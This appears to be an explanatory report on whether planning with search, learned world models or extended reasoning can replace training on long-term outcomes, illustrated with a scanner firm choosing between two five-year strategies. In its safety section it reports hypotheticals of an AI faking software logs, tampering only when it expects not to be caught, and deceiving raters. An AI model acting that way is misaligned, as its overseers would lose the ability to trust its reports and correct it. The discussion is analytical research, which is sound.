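# Search and learned world models as substitutes for trained strategic skill

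## Strategy, outcome feedback and planning: the basic ideas

Strategic skill is the ability to choose actions now that serve a distant goal, usually among other agents who react. People usually acquire it through experience: they act, wait for the result and adjust. An AI system can learn in the same way, but when results take years to arrive, it has few to learn from. Researchers in AI have therefore asked whether a system could instead find good long-term plans by computation, such as comparing possible futures, practising in a simulation or reasoning at length before it acts.

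Suppose a firm that makes hospital scanners has money for one of two five-year plans. Under the price plan, it sells its current scanner at a loss for two years, wins customers from its rivals, and raises prices once hospitals have trained their staff on its machines. Under the product plan, it holds its prices and spends the money on a new scanner that will not reach the market before year four. Rivals may match the price cut, regulators may delay the new scanner, and shrinking hospital budgets could make either plan fail. The firm asks an AI system which plan to choose. What could have taught the system to choose well?

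### Learning from results

The textbook answer is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. At each step *t* the system finds itself in some situation, or state, and picks an action; the world then moves to a new state and may pay a reward *r*. The system's aim is to make the expected total as large as possible:

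E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} ]

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and *H* is the number of steps in the attempt. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, between an action and the result that matters. For the firm's first decision, the horizon is the full five years. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of language-model agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue that the horizon is a property of the task and is unrelated to how much text a model can take in at once, so a system that can read the firm's entire archive at once may still not have learned to manage a five-year plan.

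The system can learn a policy or a value function. A policy is a rule that proposes an action in each situation, such as matching any rival's price cut within a month. A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation.

Value functions matter a good deal for long plans, because they can supply a verdict on an action before the final result is in. Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, used one to model how firms learn when the payoff comes only after a long series of actions. Their simulated firm keeps an estimate *Q(s,a)* of the worth of taking action *a* in state *s*, and after each step it revises the estimate:

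Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ R + γ Q(s′,a′) ]

*R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the new state, *a′* is the best action available there, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the scanner firm values recruiting a sales team at 10. Recruiting brings in no money by itself, so *R* is 0, but the best action in the resulting state has an estimated value of 40. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the estimate for recruiting rises from 10 to 23, years before anyone knows how the plan turned out.

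If every estimate starts at zero, the formula keeps returning zero until some attempt earns a reward, so an estimate like the 40 depends on an earlier reward. In the task that Denrell and colleagues studied, only one state gave a reward, and value spread backwards from that state over repeated attempts. A value function therefore lets a learner learn a lot from a little outcome feedback (a training signal based on how things turned out after a whole course of action), but some attempt has to reach the reward first. Spreading credit quickly over a long chain of earlier actions helped the model firm learn faster, but it risked crediting actions that had nothing to do with the result.

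### Planning with a model

A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from an action. Given the state of the scanner market and a 20% price cut, it might predict next quarter's orders and the rivals' likely replies. Applying the model repeatedly to its own predictions produces a rollout, a simulated course of events. Search means comparing the predicted results of many possible courses of action before choosing one.

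Exhaustive search is infeasible even for a crude version of the firm's problem. With five options each quarter, there are 5²⁰ possible sequences over five years, or about 95 trillion. Practical systems reduce this number by examining only the few options a policy proposes and by stopping early. A search that stops after one year has only 625 sequences to compare, but a value function must then estimate how each would turn out over the remaining four years. Most of the long-range judgement in such a system therefore comes from the value function.

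A system can use a world model when it makes a decision or beforehand, and much of the argument over planning depends on which is meant. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes decision-time planning, where the system consults the model to pick an action, from background planning, where it uses the model to improve a policy. A system that plans at decision time simulates both of the firm's plans on the day of the board meeting. One that plans in the background has already practised on simulated markets, and on the day it uses its policy to choose without consulting the model. This report calls background planning "imagination training" when it consists of reinforcement learning on rollouts from a world model instead of on real experience. Dreamer, a family of systems that learn control tasks and video games,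 works this way. The game-playing system MuZero searches when it chooses a move and also trains its policy on the search results.

If the board decides in year two that it wants market share rather than profit, a decision-time planner can immediately rescore the same rollouts, whereas a trained policy may need retraining. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that the decision-time planner is also exposed to the model's errors again at every step. Hamrick and colleagues add that decision-time planning may fall short where rewards are sparse or the game is strategic, and both conditions hold for the firm's problem.

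### Why real results are scarce

An executive who carries out five-year plans one after another sees perhaps eight results in a career. Drug developers wait longer, since a new drug takes about ten years on average to get from conception to market, according to *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, a modelling study of how firms learn when outcomes come long after actions. In earlier experiments reviewed in the study, even small delays in feedback made people's decisions markedly worse, and people struggled to improve despite practice, full information about how the task worked, or high pay for good results.

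The firm makes hundreds of decisions before it eventually gets a single result. If that result is only "the plan succeeded" or "the plan failed", it carries at most one bit of information, which the learner must somehow divide among all those decisions. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Language-model agents already face it on tasks far shorter than five years because, as *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, most such tasks give a single reward at the end. One remedy is to have people grade every step. Chen and colleagues cite a mathematics experiment in which this worked much better than grading final answers alone, but it required 800,000 human labels. A grader can check a line of algebra but can't know whether the firm was right to recruit a sales team in month three, because that depends on what happens in year five.

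The result also depends on things other than the plan. A sound plan can fail because of a recession, a foolish one can succeed because a rival blunders, and rivals keep learning and changing. Suppose the price plan would succeed 50% of the time and the product plan 60%. Telling them apart by trial would take about 390 runs of each plan at the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference).

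The firm can run only one of them, and only once, because it cannot restart the scanner market from year zero to try the other. Much current training relies on comparing repeated attempts at the same task, which is impossible here. *Self-Credit* (2026), for example, draws extra information from a single end-of-task reward by comparing a model's successful and failed attempts at the same prompt. The method is sensible for search and research tasks because a developer can restart them at will.

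Records of other firms are of limited help, because the firms that launched new products in the past may have been richer or better run, or may have faced weaker rivals. This firm needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if it had chosen the other plan and everything else had stayed the same. The Physical Intelligence Team's procedure is to infer the hidden circumstances behind what actually happened, change the one decision, and then predict the outcome with those circumstances held fixed. However, several causal models can fit the observed record equally well and still predict different outcomes for the plan the firm didn't choose. More data of the same kind will not necessarily show which model is right.

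### The arithmetic of dead ends

Some mistakes end a plan outright. The firm loses its safety licence, say, or signs an exclusive contract that shuts it out of its largest market. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of a mistake like that, independently of the others. The chance of surviving *N* steps is then 0.99ᴺ. It drops below one half at step 69, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. For a 500-step attempt, which is roughly two consequential decisions a week for five years, it is

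0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.7%. To give itself even odds, the firm would have to push the risk per step down to about 0.14%.

This is bad for the firm and worse for anyone trying to learn from its results. Only about one attempt in 150 reaches the end. A system that learned by trial and error would collect failed attempts, most ending within the first year or two, and would rarely learn what makes a difference in year five.

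It is unclear whether the failure rate of real agents is constant, as the 1% figure assumes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate explained the performance of AI agents on a suite of 170 software and reasoning tasks fairly well. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's later conclusion that the failure rate declines as a task goes on, but questions it because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. For example, if half of all plans carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 0.1%, about 31% survive 500 steps, and nearly all the survivors are of the safer kind. The group's failure rate therefore drops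 sharply, even though the risk per step of each plan stays the same.

The larger simplification is the assumption that errors are never repaired. Wang and colleagues illustrate the alternative with made-up numbers. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of slipping into error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal. Without any repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also brings a 25% chance of repairing the error, about 60% do. The 0.7% is therefore a baseline, not a forecast for real firms, which notice and fix mistakes. It applies most to steps a firm cannot undo, such as signing an exclusive contract, and less to those it can reverse, such as a price cut.

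### Three substitutes and what they need

A large part of planning's appeal is that a system could simulate many strategies that would ruin the firm, using only computing time, and then avoid them in practice. There are three main proposals for getting strategic skill this way, and all of them require something to build on.

Search would run both plans forward when the agent has to choose and compare where they lead. It requires a world model, or exact rules such as those of chess, and a way to score the futures at which it stops. Chen and colleagues observe in their survey that once agents search over actions whose outcomes only the environment can reveal, the bottleneck shifts from the search method to the resources needed to evaluate each branch and the accuracy of that evaluation.

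Imagination training would put a policy through thousands of simulated five-year plans and reward it for how each one ended. The simulation must remain accurate in whatever situations the policy learns to bring about, including how rivals respond. It must also contain a measure of success, since a model that predicts sales but leaves out the firm's reputation will train a policy that squanders it. Training also exploits the model's errors. The Physical Intelligence Team describes a planner as an adversarial user of its own model, because it searches for the actions with the highest predicted return and so tends to find errors that make a plan look better than it is. If the model learned from years in which no rival ever answered a price cut, it will overestimate the return from cutting prices.

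Extended reasoning is a long chain of thought that a language model writes before it answers or acts. It needs no separate simulator. For example, a model advising a firm on a price cut might write that the firm's two larger rivals can afford to match it, work through what the firm would do next, and then make a recommendation. This is useful only if the model has learned the relevant knowledge of markets and rivals in training and can catch its own bad steps. Chen and colleagues report that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

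Patchy knowledge can also be a risk. In the simulations of *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, learners looked for a reward at the end of a labyrinth-like task, and some had correct clues about what to do at certain points. Learners with only a few clues could do worse than learners with none, because they came to overvalue moves that led towards a clue, even when those moves were detours from the goal. The learners were simple programs, not language models, so the result is suggestive at most. Still, a system that knows a great deal about price wars and little about medical regulation might well steer the firm towards situations it knows about, even when they are detours from the firm's goal.

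### Real feedback and any feedback

Discussions of these proposals often confuse two questions: whether a system gets long-horizon feedback from the real world, and whether it gets any long-horizon feedback, including from simulation. The two are easy to confuse in board games such as chess, because the rules are known exactly and a win in the program's own simulation is as good as a win anywhere else.

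A system advising the scanner firm could have had plenty of long-horizon feedback, none of it from real outcomes. It might have practised on ten thousand simulated five-year plans and learned from how each ended. A second system might have trained only on jobs with results inside a day, such as writing code and checking contracts, and now reason its way to a recommendation. It would have had no long-horizon feedback, real or simulated. It may have read histories of many firms, but those record how other people's plans turned out, and nobody has scored its own choices that way. If the first system chose well, that would be evidence that simulated outcomes can stand in for real ones. Only a success by the second system would bear on whether strategic skill can arise with no training on long-run outcomes.

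There are three main positions in this disagreement. The first is that planning can replace training on long-term outcomes, because a system with enough short-range knowledge can work out the long-range consequences for itself. The second is that planning still requires ground truth, meaning facts against which an output or prediction can be checked. The policy no longer has to learn from five-year results, but someone still has to find out whether the world model or the value function is right about year five. The third, which Barak and Edelman defend in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, is that long-range planning has limited returns however a system acquires the ability, because markets and societies become unpredictable beyond a certain point in the future, even to a very capable planner.

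## The case that planning can replace training on long-term outcomes

In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a general reason to think that a system could plan well over years without training on the results of such plans. A system in a narrow domain can memorise heuristics, he said, but long time horizons, like unfamiliar environments and small amounts of data, require a system that can "get more out of less". If so, having few results from five-year plans to train on would be an instance of a problem that any general intelligence has to solve anyway.

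### The moon and the billion dollars

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the boldest version of the argument in a reply to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had written that training on very long-horizon rewards can take a lot of time and that the data can be scarce. Byrnes answered that going to the moon was also a long-horizon task, yet "humans did not need to train on it"; they did it with the same brains people have had for millennia.

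Byrnes then proposed a test case. An owner gives an AI a bank account holding $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if he can one day withdraw $1 billion from it. After the withdrawal he waits a year before pressing, while he looks for law-breaking or other "funny business", which he alone defines. Byrnes assumes that the AI cares only about the button and cannot yet steal it or brainwash the owner, though he admits that this is rather implausible for a machine that can make a billion dollars on its own. The owner only has to check the account and hire competent lawyers and accountants, so he doesn't need to be good at judging business strategy.

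Turning $100,000 into $1 billion in ten years takes growth of about 150% a year. No developer could train an AI on thousands of completed attempts at this. But human founders haven't had such training either, so if lacking it meant the AI must fail, that would also "prove", as Byrnes puts it, that no person could decide to make a billion dollars and succeed.

The example separates two uses of reward: training a system and giving it a goal. Training usually takes a great many rewards to produce a skill. The owner presses the button only once, at the very end, so the AI can aim for that reward but can't learn anything from it that would help along the way. Similarly, a first-time founder can aim for a fortune, but her know-how comes from elsewhere. Carlsmith may be right that long-horizon rewards are too scarce to train on, but an AI might still pursue a distant reward with skills it learned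 in other ways.

The example shows that success without specific training is possible, but not that it is likely. Only a few thousand of the many millions of people who have started companies have become billionaires, and luck may explain a good part of their success. An AI with the founders' success rate would almost always fall short of a billion dollars. Its owner could run a thousand copies with a thousand accounts and keep whichever did best, but that would be the trial and error that planning was supposed to replace.

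### What the moon programme had to go on

President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing in 1961, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. Nobody at NASA had landed people on the moon before, but the engineers saw the results of their work throughout. NASA's first six Ranger probes failed before the seventh sent back close-up pictures of the moon in 1964. Gemini crews practised docking in Earth orbit, engineers fired the rocket's stages on test stands, and two months before the landing Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

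The flight controllers also learned from simulated failures. In a rehearsal shortly before the flight, they aborted a landing because of a computer alarm that did not warrant it. After their trainers pointed out the mistake, they listed the alarms and the right response to each. When a similar alarm went off during the real descent, they let the landing continue.

The Soviet Union had the same goal as the United States and people with the same kind of brains. Its N1 moon rocket failed on all four launches, and its engineers had never fired the complete first stage on the ground before flying it. The Soviet programme also started late and had less money, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that early testing contributed a lot to the American programme's success.

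Byrnes's argument refutes the claim that planners need completed moon landings to learn from. But it does not show that anyone can plan eight years ahead correctly without feedback along the way, because NASA broke the long task into short ones and found out how each went.

The scanner firm can bench-test a prototype and try a price cut in one region. But a regional trial won't show whether its larger rivals would start a price war in year three, and rivals change their behaviour once they see what the firm is doing.

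NASA's planners also started with a great deal of inherited ability and knowledge. They had evolved brains that learn a new domain from few examples, and they could draw on physics, accounting and several centuries of engineering. Institutions such as the armed forces and the aircraft industry had already learned, often from fatal accidents, how to run large projects and test dangerous machines.

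An AI trained on human text inherits the cultural part most fully. Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (word fragments) a year. At that rate, a training set of a trillion tokens amounts to about 500,000 years of reading, including textbooks, accident reports and the memoirs of people who ran large projects. The AI gets only part of what institutions know, because much of it is never written down and organisations seldom publish their failures. It inherits from evolution indirectly, since text records the judgements of evolved brains. A model that predicts the text well will pick up some of their patterns, but this does not give it the brain's way of learning from a few tries. Text also contains no test results for a machine that nobody has built yet, so the AI or its owner has to run those tests.

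### From 100 days to 10,000

Ngo and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, debated the same question in the GPT-3 era. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems trained by trial and error steer society towards goals that are easy to measure. Ngo asked how developers could train a system this way when results take months to arrive, such as whether a certain type of extortion leads to an arrest. He thought developers would more likely teach systems to reason on tasks with short feedback loops, and that the systems would then apply this skill to tasks with long ones. People do something similar when they enter a new field with only spoken instructions.

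Christiano replied with a question about prediction. If a system makes good predictions over 1, 10 and 100 minutes, is there much reason to think it will make good ones over 1,000? He called this a wide-open empirical question, and said that many people in machine learning expect such generalisation to work. He also listed ways in which a model might get from a horizon of 100 days to one of 10,000:

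- It gathers money and other flexible influence today, and tomorrow switches to a policy for the remaining 99 days, or the remaining 9,999. The sensible first move is much the same in both cases.
- It has a short-term predictor and applies it over more and more steps.
- It works out by deduction which actions are good over the longer period. Deduction seems to carry over well from a messy set of known facts to very different new ones.
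- It has learned to group seconds into minutes, minutes into hours and so on up to weeks, and uses the same procedure to group weeks into months and months into years.
- It reasons in some way that is hard to describe but happens to generalise. Developers who train over longer and longer horizons, such as 3 seconds, 30 seconds and 5 minutes, will gradually weed out the ways of reasoning that don't.

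He mentioned one more candidate separately, temporal-difference learning, in which a model learns to predict its own later judgement.

These routes require very different amounts of foresight. The first, gathering cash and keeping options open, requires hardly any. This makes it the most robust route but also the least helpful for choosing between the price plan and the product plan, since both spend the cash. Deduction would help with that choice if the premises were right. But the premises that matter most here are ones like "Our rivals can't afford to match a price cut," which valid inference can't show to be true.

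Ngo mainly objected that a longer version of a task is often a different task. For example, increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, but over a year it might mean doing original research. He allowed that prediction might be an exception, because it is such a natural concept. Christiano agreed that making money over 100 minutes has little to do with making money over a year, but thought this would push developers towards longer horizons, since the short versions are nearly useless. He argued that tasks long enough to be useful already involve preparing for the future and acquiring influence, so they resemble still longer tasks.

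He also thought the remaining gap was small. If training covers everything from one second to one month, it already spans about six orders of magnitude, and going from a month to two years adds little more than one. The scanner firm's five years would add just under two. The argument is persuasive only if difficulty grows with the logarithm of time, and whether it does depends on the system the planner is trying to predict.

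Vilimelis Aceituno (2025) studied this dependence in autoregressive models, which forecast by feeding their own predictions back in. Models trained on long horizons also did well at short-term forecasts. Models trained on short horizons did worse at long range. Their disadvantage was exponential in chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, but only linear in systems that settle into a repeating cycle. Hospitals' yearly budget rounds may repeat in this way, but a price war probably doesn't. However, training on long horizons makes the optimisation problem harder, exponentially so for chaotic systems.

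Most AI weather models make seasonal forecasts by chaining many short ones, so their errors accumulate, and the historical record contains too few examples of the slow changes that make seasons predictable. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by using 10,000 years of simulated climate to train models that forecast in long steps. Their approach partly supports the view that planning can replace training on long-term outcomes, because the long-horizon data came from simulation rather than real history. But they still generated an enormous amount of that data for training, which they probably would not have done if short-range skill were enough for long-range forecasts.

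Christiano expected something similar. He thought that a system trained to predict one day ahead would at first fail at 10 or 100 days, and that a moderate amount of further training at the longer range could improve it greatly. He considered 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans a realistic number to collect. On this view, a system learns most of what it needs from short-range training and the rest from a small amount of long-range data. This claim is weaker than Byrnes's and more believable.

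### What next-word prediction already teaches

In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, a sceptic asked how an AI could gain a practical understanding of long-term planning from training on short time scales alone. Christiano answered that language models are trained only to predict the next word, yet "have a reasonable understanding of the long-term dynamics of the world". He expected that understanding to keep improving even if the training horizon did not get longer. The sceptic replied that there will always be too little data for predictions about complex real systems over long periods.

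Christiano's observation is correct because a text can span a long stretch of time, even though each next word is only a short step in it. A business history can cover a five-year price war in two pages, and a model will predict the last paragraph better if it has learned how price wars tend to end. Next-word prediction therefore does contain long-horizon information, much of it about real outcomes, though of other people's choices. The scanner firm benefits from knowing that price wars usually hurt everyone who joins them, but it would need to know much more to win one.

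There is also some evidence that skill on short tasks does not carry over evenly to long ones. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* points out that AI models can manage longer tasks in some domains than in others, which a small risk of failure at each step cannot explain by itself. It also suggests that long tasks may put models in situations unlike those in their training. If only general reasoning ability mattered, the differences between domains should be smaller.

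### LeCun, Silver and Sutton

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has long argued for planning with learned world models over reinforcement learning. In his design, a system learns to predict by watching the world, then searches at decision time for the actions whose predicted results best fit its goal. It would plan at several levels of detail to reach distant goals. His usual example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The traveller plans to get to the airport and catch a plane, then breaks the first step into going down to the street and finding a taxi, rather than planning the whole trip as a sequence of muscle movements. LeCun considers how a machine could learn such levels for itself an unsolved problem.

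V-JEPA 2, a system Meta released in 2025, shows how far planning without outcome feedback has progressed in physical tasks. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects with robot arms in laboratories from which it had no data, without ever having received a reward for doing so. But it planned over a very short horizon, and the objects it handled don't react strategically.

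David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, take a different position in a 2025 essay on what they call the "era of experience". The essay is not a reply to LeCun, and they too want agents to plan with world models, but they worry about reasoning that is never tested against the world. They observe that an AI trained to imitate human thought from a few centuries ago would have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and that people got beyond Newton by forming hypotheses, running experiments and seeing what happened. They want agents that learn over months or years from a continuous stream of their own actions and the measured consequences.

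LeCun would still use reinforcement learning to correct the world model or the estimate of value when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a system can learn by watching before it has to act. Systems that control robot arms have turned out to learn a great deal this way. Neither side has a comparable demonstration for plans like the scanner firm's, where early results can correct the model's estimate of hospital demand without changing its predictions about year five.

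### Why the argument matters for safety

If planning can replace training on long-term outcomes, the scarcity of long-horizon data is not a good reason to expect AI systems to be bad at long-term strategy. Some people are reassured that nobody can train an AI on thousands of attempts to gain political power over a decade, but a system could learn to reason in software engineering and science, learn about politics from books, and combine the two. Christiano listed routes to longer horizons to explain the fear that AI systems will eventually plan further ahead than anything they met in training. His weaker version, in which a moderate amount of long-range data is enough, also offers little reassurance, because developers have a strong commercial reason to collect that data.

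Being able to plan years ahead is still different from wanting to. Ngo expected systems to carry over a general motivation to follow instructions, which would make their long-range skill far less dangerous. Christiano thought it at least as natural for them to learn to do whatever earns a high rating, and that over long horizons this could mean deceiving the raters.

In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, Christiano also described how developers could create long-term goals by accident. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and scores it on how the software performs in its first hour of use. Some versions of the AI learn to fake the logs. The company finds out weeks later, labels those cases as bad behaviour and trains on them. The AI may learn to leave the logs alone, or to do so only when the company would eventually notice tampering. In the second case, it now has a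 goal that extends weeks ahead, although the company only wanted a short job done. Christiano put the chance that tampering becomes a significant problem at perhaps 40% if developers kept to roughly the methods of the time, and called the number a wild guess. Another participant objected that faked results would hurt companies' profits, giving them good reason to fix the cause. Christiano replied that more training of the same sort would often be the quickest fix and could hide the problem without solving it.

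People assessing whether an AI is dangerous therefore can't learn much about how far ahead it can plan from a list of the tasks it trained on. Direct tests of long-range planning would be better evidence, but long-term outcomes are scarce, which makes such planning hard to test as well as to train.

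## The case that the need for ground truth only moves

Even if planning spares a system from training on the results of long plans, another part of the system may still have to be right about the distant future. On this view, developers still need facts to check that part against, and planning changes only which facts they need.

An early version of the argument appeared in the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. One participant worried that an AI might find long-term strategies for spreading its values before anyone noticed what it could do. Another replied that this assumed very good long-term planning, which would probably be "one of the last capabilities that AI systems get". The first participant answered that long-term planning requires both a good planning algorithm and a good world model. They argued that AI systems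 would have vastly superhuman planning algorithms, and arguably already did, so "the real bottleneck is the world-model".

The same participant thought that long-term planning amounts to short-term planning in a hierarchical model, one that can also describe the world in large steps. In such a model, "launch the new scanner" might be a single step, and the firm's five-year plan might have only six. With five options at each step, there are 15,625 sequences, which a computer can easily compare. But the model must first learn what such a large step leads to, which is much harder than learning how a price cut affects next month's orders.

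The participant suggested that a few good "general value functions" might be enough, without a complete model. These are learned estimates of particular long-run quantities, such as how long a rival will keep matching the firm's prices. An AI with only a few of them would be very capable, but only in a narrow area.

### Carlsmith on slow and scarce rewards

Byrnes's moon argument responds to a remark about long-horizon rewards in Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could take over the research needed to make AI safe, and much of the essay is about how people would tell good work from bad. He notes that some work that is hard to judge now will get a clear score later. For example, a business strategy eventually makes money or doesn't. But he argues that training on such distant rewards can take "a lot of serial time" and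 that the data points can be scarce.

A very rich investor could make the data less scarce by funding hundreds of firms to try the price plan at once, but could not remove the delay. A learner has to see the result of its first attempt before it can use that result to improve the second, so ten rounds of five-year plans take 50 years, however many firms take part. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said in June 2026 that developers were running reinforcement learning over "a week at most", which is far shorter than a five-year plan.

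Carlsmith's model case of easy evaluation is predicting internet text, where the next word immediately shows whether the prediction was right. Predictions like these are easier to score than strategy, which makes it attractive to train a system on predictions and leave the strategy to planning. He also thinks developers might train AI systems on tasks with clear scores until their general abilities carry over to tasks that nobody can score well. He worries that this might take much more powerful systems, which would be more likely to work against their developers.

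### Three places for an error

Suppose the scanner firm's AI system simulates both plans and recommends the price plan. The recommendation could be wrong because the model's predictions were inaccurate, because the system scored the end of a simulated plan incorrectly, or because it relied on a simulation that was too unreliable to use.

In the simulation, the price cut brings in 30% more orders, the largest rival matches it after a year, and hospitals stay with the firm when prices go up again in year three. The firm can check the first prediction within a quarter by cutting prices in one region. Records of earlier price wars could correct the second, although they involve other rivals in other years. The third is the hardest to check, because the firm will have its own data only after selling scanners at a loss for two years. Until then, the best evidence is what hospitals did when suppliers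 of other equipment raised their prices.

Suppose every prediction is correct. After five years, the price plan leaves the firm with 40% of the market and hardly any cash, while the product plan leaves it with 20% and the best scanner. Which is better depends partly on what such positions lead to in later years, and the histories of firms in similar positions could correct a mistake about this. It also depends on what the owners want, which the system can learn only from them. A planner needs some such standard. Byrnes points out that MuZero, the game-playing system, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

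A critic of Byrnes imagined a version of chess in which rooks and bishops could move only four squares at a time. A programmer could edit the rules in an old chess program and its search would work as before, but its scores for positions would be off because a rook would no longer be worth five pawns. The critic guessed 3.5, and a programmer could test that guess by having the program play itself a few thousand times. The scanner firm has no comparable way to find out what 40% of the market is worth.

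People might supply the scores instead. In a reply to comments on his essay, Carlsmith observed that someone can judge whether a long-term plan is good without pursuing a long-term goal, and could do it "over five minutes in exchange for a piece of candy". Training on such judgments would avoid the wait for a plan's results, but the judgments may be wrong about what the plan would lead to years later.

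In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why such mistakes matter. A system trained on human approval learns to produce work that looks right to its reviewers, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they are unlikely to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the point applies more generally. If the firm's directors tend to underestimate how fast rivals react, a system trained on their verdicts will learn to propose plans with the same weakness.

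### Knowing when to trust a simulation

Even a poor simulation is useful to a firm that knows where the simulation fails. If the system had evidence that its predictions about rivals were worthless beyond 18 months, it could recommend a plan that did not depend on them. Getting that evidence requires a record of old predictions, each with a date and a stated confidence, to compare with what happened. The record has to separate short-range predictions from long-range ones, because a model that predicts next quarter's orders well may still be useless for predicting year five.

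Carlsmith describes a test that could help. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train an AI on level one and test it on level two. The result is evidence about how it would do on level three. Similarly, the firm could train a model on one-quarter forecasts and use old records to test it at one year and then at two. Success at two years would justify some trust in the five-year forecast, but not much if rivals are likely to change their behaviour in year three.

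Agreement between simulations is a less reliable sign than it seems. Suppose ten simulations all favour the price plan, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. If all ten models learned from the same years, in which no rival ever answered a price cut, the chance could be close to 20%. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a serious problem for AI-generated research, because AI agents share training data, training methods and often the same network weights. They add that people can go badly wrong when they combine such evidence even if each piece of it is sound.

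In most fields, repeated testing eventually exposes a shared mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the 19th century and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. It would work even less well for the scanner firm, which can try its strategy only once.

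### A catch-22 in training chains of thought

A language model that reasons at length needs no separate simulator, but it still has to learn to reason. In the usual training method, the model writes many chains of thought for a problem, a checker marks the ones that reach the right answer, and training makes chains like those more likely. A participant in an online discussion of AI training described a catch-22 in this method, which is that there is nothing to reward if no attempt succeeds.

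The participant was answering the suggestion that practice on extremely hard theorems would teach a model which subproblems are worth working on. A model that is bad at choosing subproblems will almost never prove such a theorem, so it won't get the rewards that were supposed to teach it to choose. The participant guessed that developers would need to sample a million attempts of a million tokens each to get one good answer.

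If a proof requires 20 good choices and the model makes each one correctly half the time, about one attempt in a million succeeds. If it gets each choice right 80% of the time, about one in 87 succeeds. Developers might therefore make a hopeless problem trainable by first improving the model moderately on easier ones.

Other participants in the discussion gave similar replies. One pointed out that right answers are often less rare than they look, since even a language model with only 70 million parameters did surprisingly well on a set of mathematics problems when it had 10,000 tries at each. Another expected developers to double the average length of their training problems every six months. The optimists have turned out to be right about mathematics, where AI systems have now proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

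But a computer can check a formal proof quickly, so developers can let a system fail a vast number of times as it learns mathematics. Business strategy lacks this advantage. Training tasks that start at a week long would reach about five years after eight doublings. At two doublings a year, that should take four years, yet a single round of real attempts at the final length would take five. Developers could speed this up by simulating the plans, but only if the simulation is accurate.

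Byrnes could accept all this and still think that an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 billion without practice, because the two arguments are about different kinds of system. The catch-22 applies to language models that learn from rewarded chains of thought. The *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* covers both the "thin layer" of consequentialism (choosing actions for their results) that such training adds and "brainlike AGI", a qualitatively different next generation of AI. The moon argument shows only that some kind of planner can succeed, and the planners were human brains. An engineer sees early on that a design is unpromising, drops it and remembers why, rather than drafting a million complete moon programmes and keeping the one that works.

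Byrnes has argued that brainlike systems couldn't do anything useful without some reinforcement learning, though he counts temporal-difference learning as a form of it. So his position is closer than the moon argument suggests to the view that the need for ground truth moves rather than disappears.

### Why moving the need can still help

Planning could achieve something useful by moving the need for ground truth from complete strategies to predictions, because predictions are much easier to collect and check. In five years, the firm gets one result for its strategy, but if it forecasts 50 quantities every quarter, it gets 1,000 results for its predictions. It can also test its model on other firms' price cuts and on decades of old records without risking its own money.

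A good model of how hospitals buy scanners is also easier to reuse than the result of one price plan. The firm can use the model to judge both of its plans and others that nobody has thought of yet, but it can learn little about a different plan from the failure of one.

The 1,000 results are less useful than they might appear. Most of them concern routine matters such as next quarter's orders, while the choice between the plans may depend on whether one rival starts a price war. Many will also be correlated, since a single recession can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. The reply still seems right about predictions, but it is less convincing about trust. The only direct way to learn whether five-year forecasts are reliable is to check them against what happened, which takes nearly as long as waiting for the results of five-year plans.

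### Prediction as the warning sign

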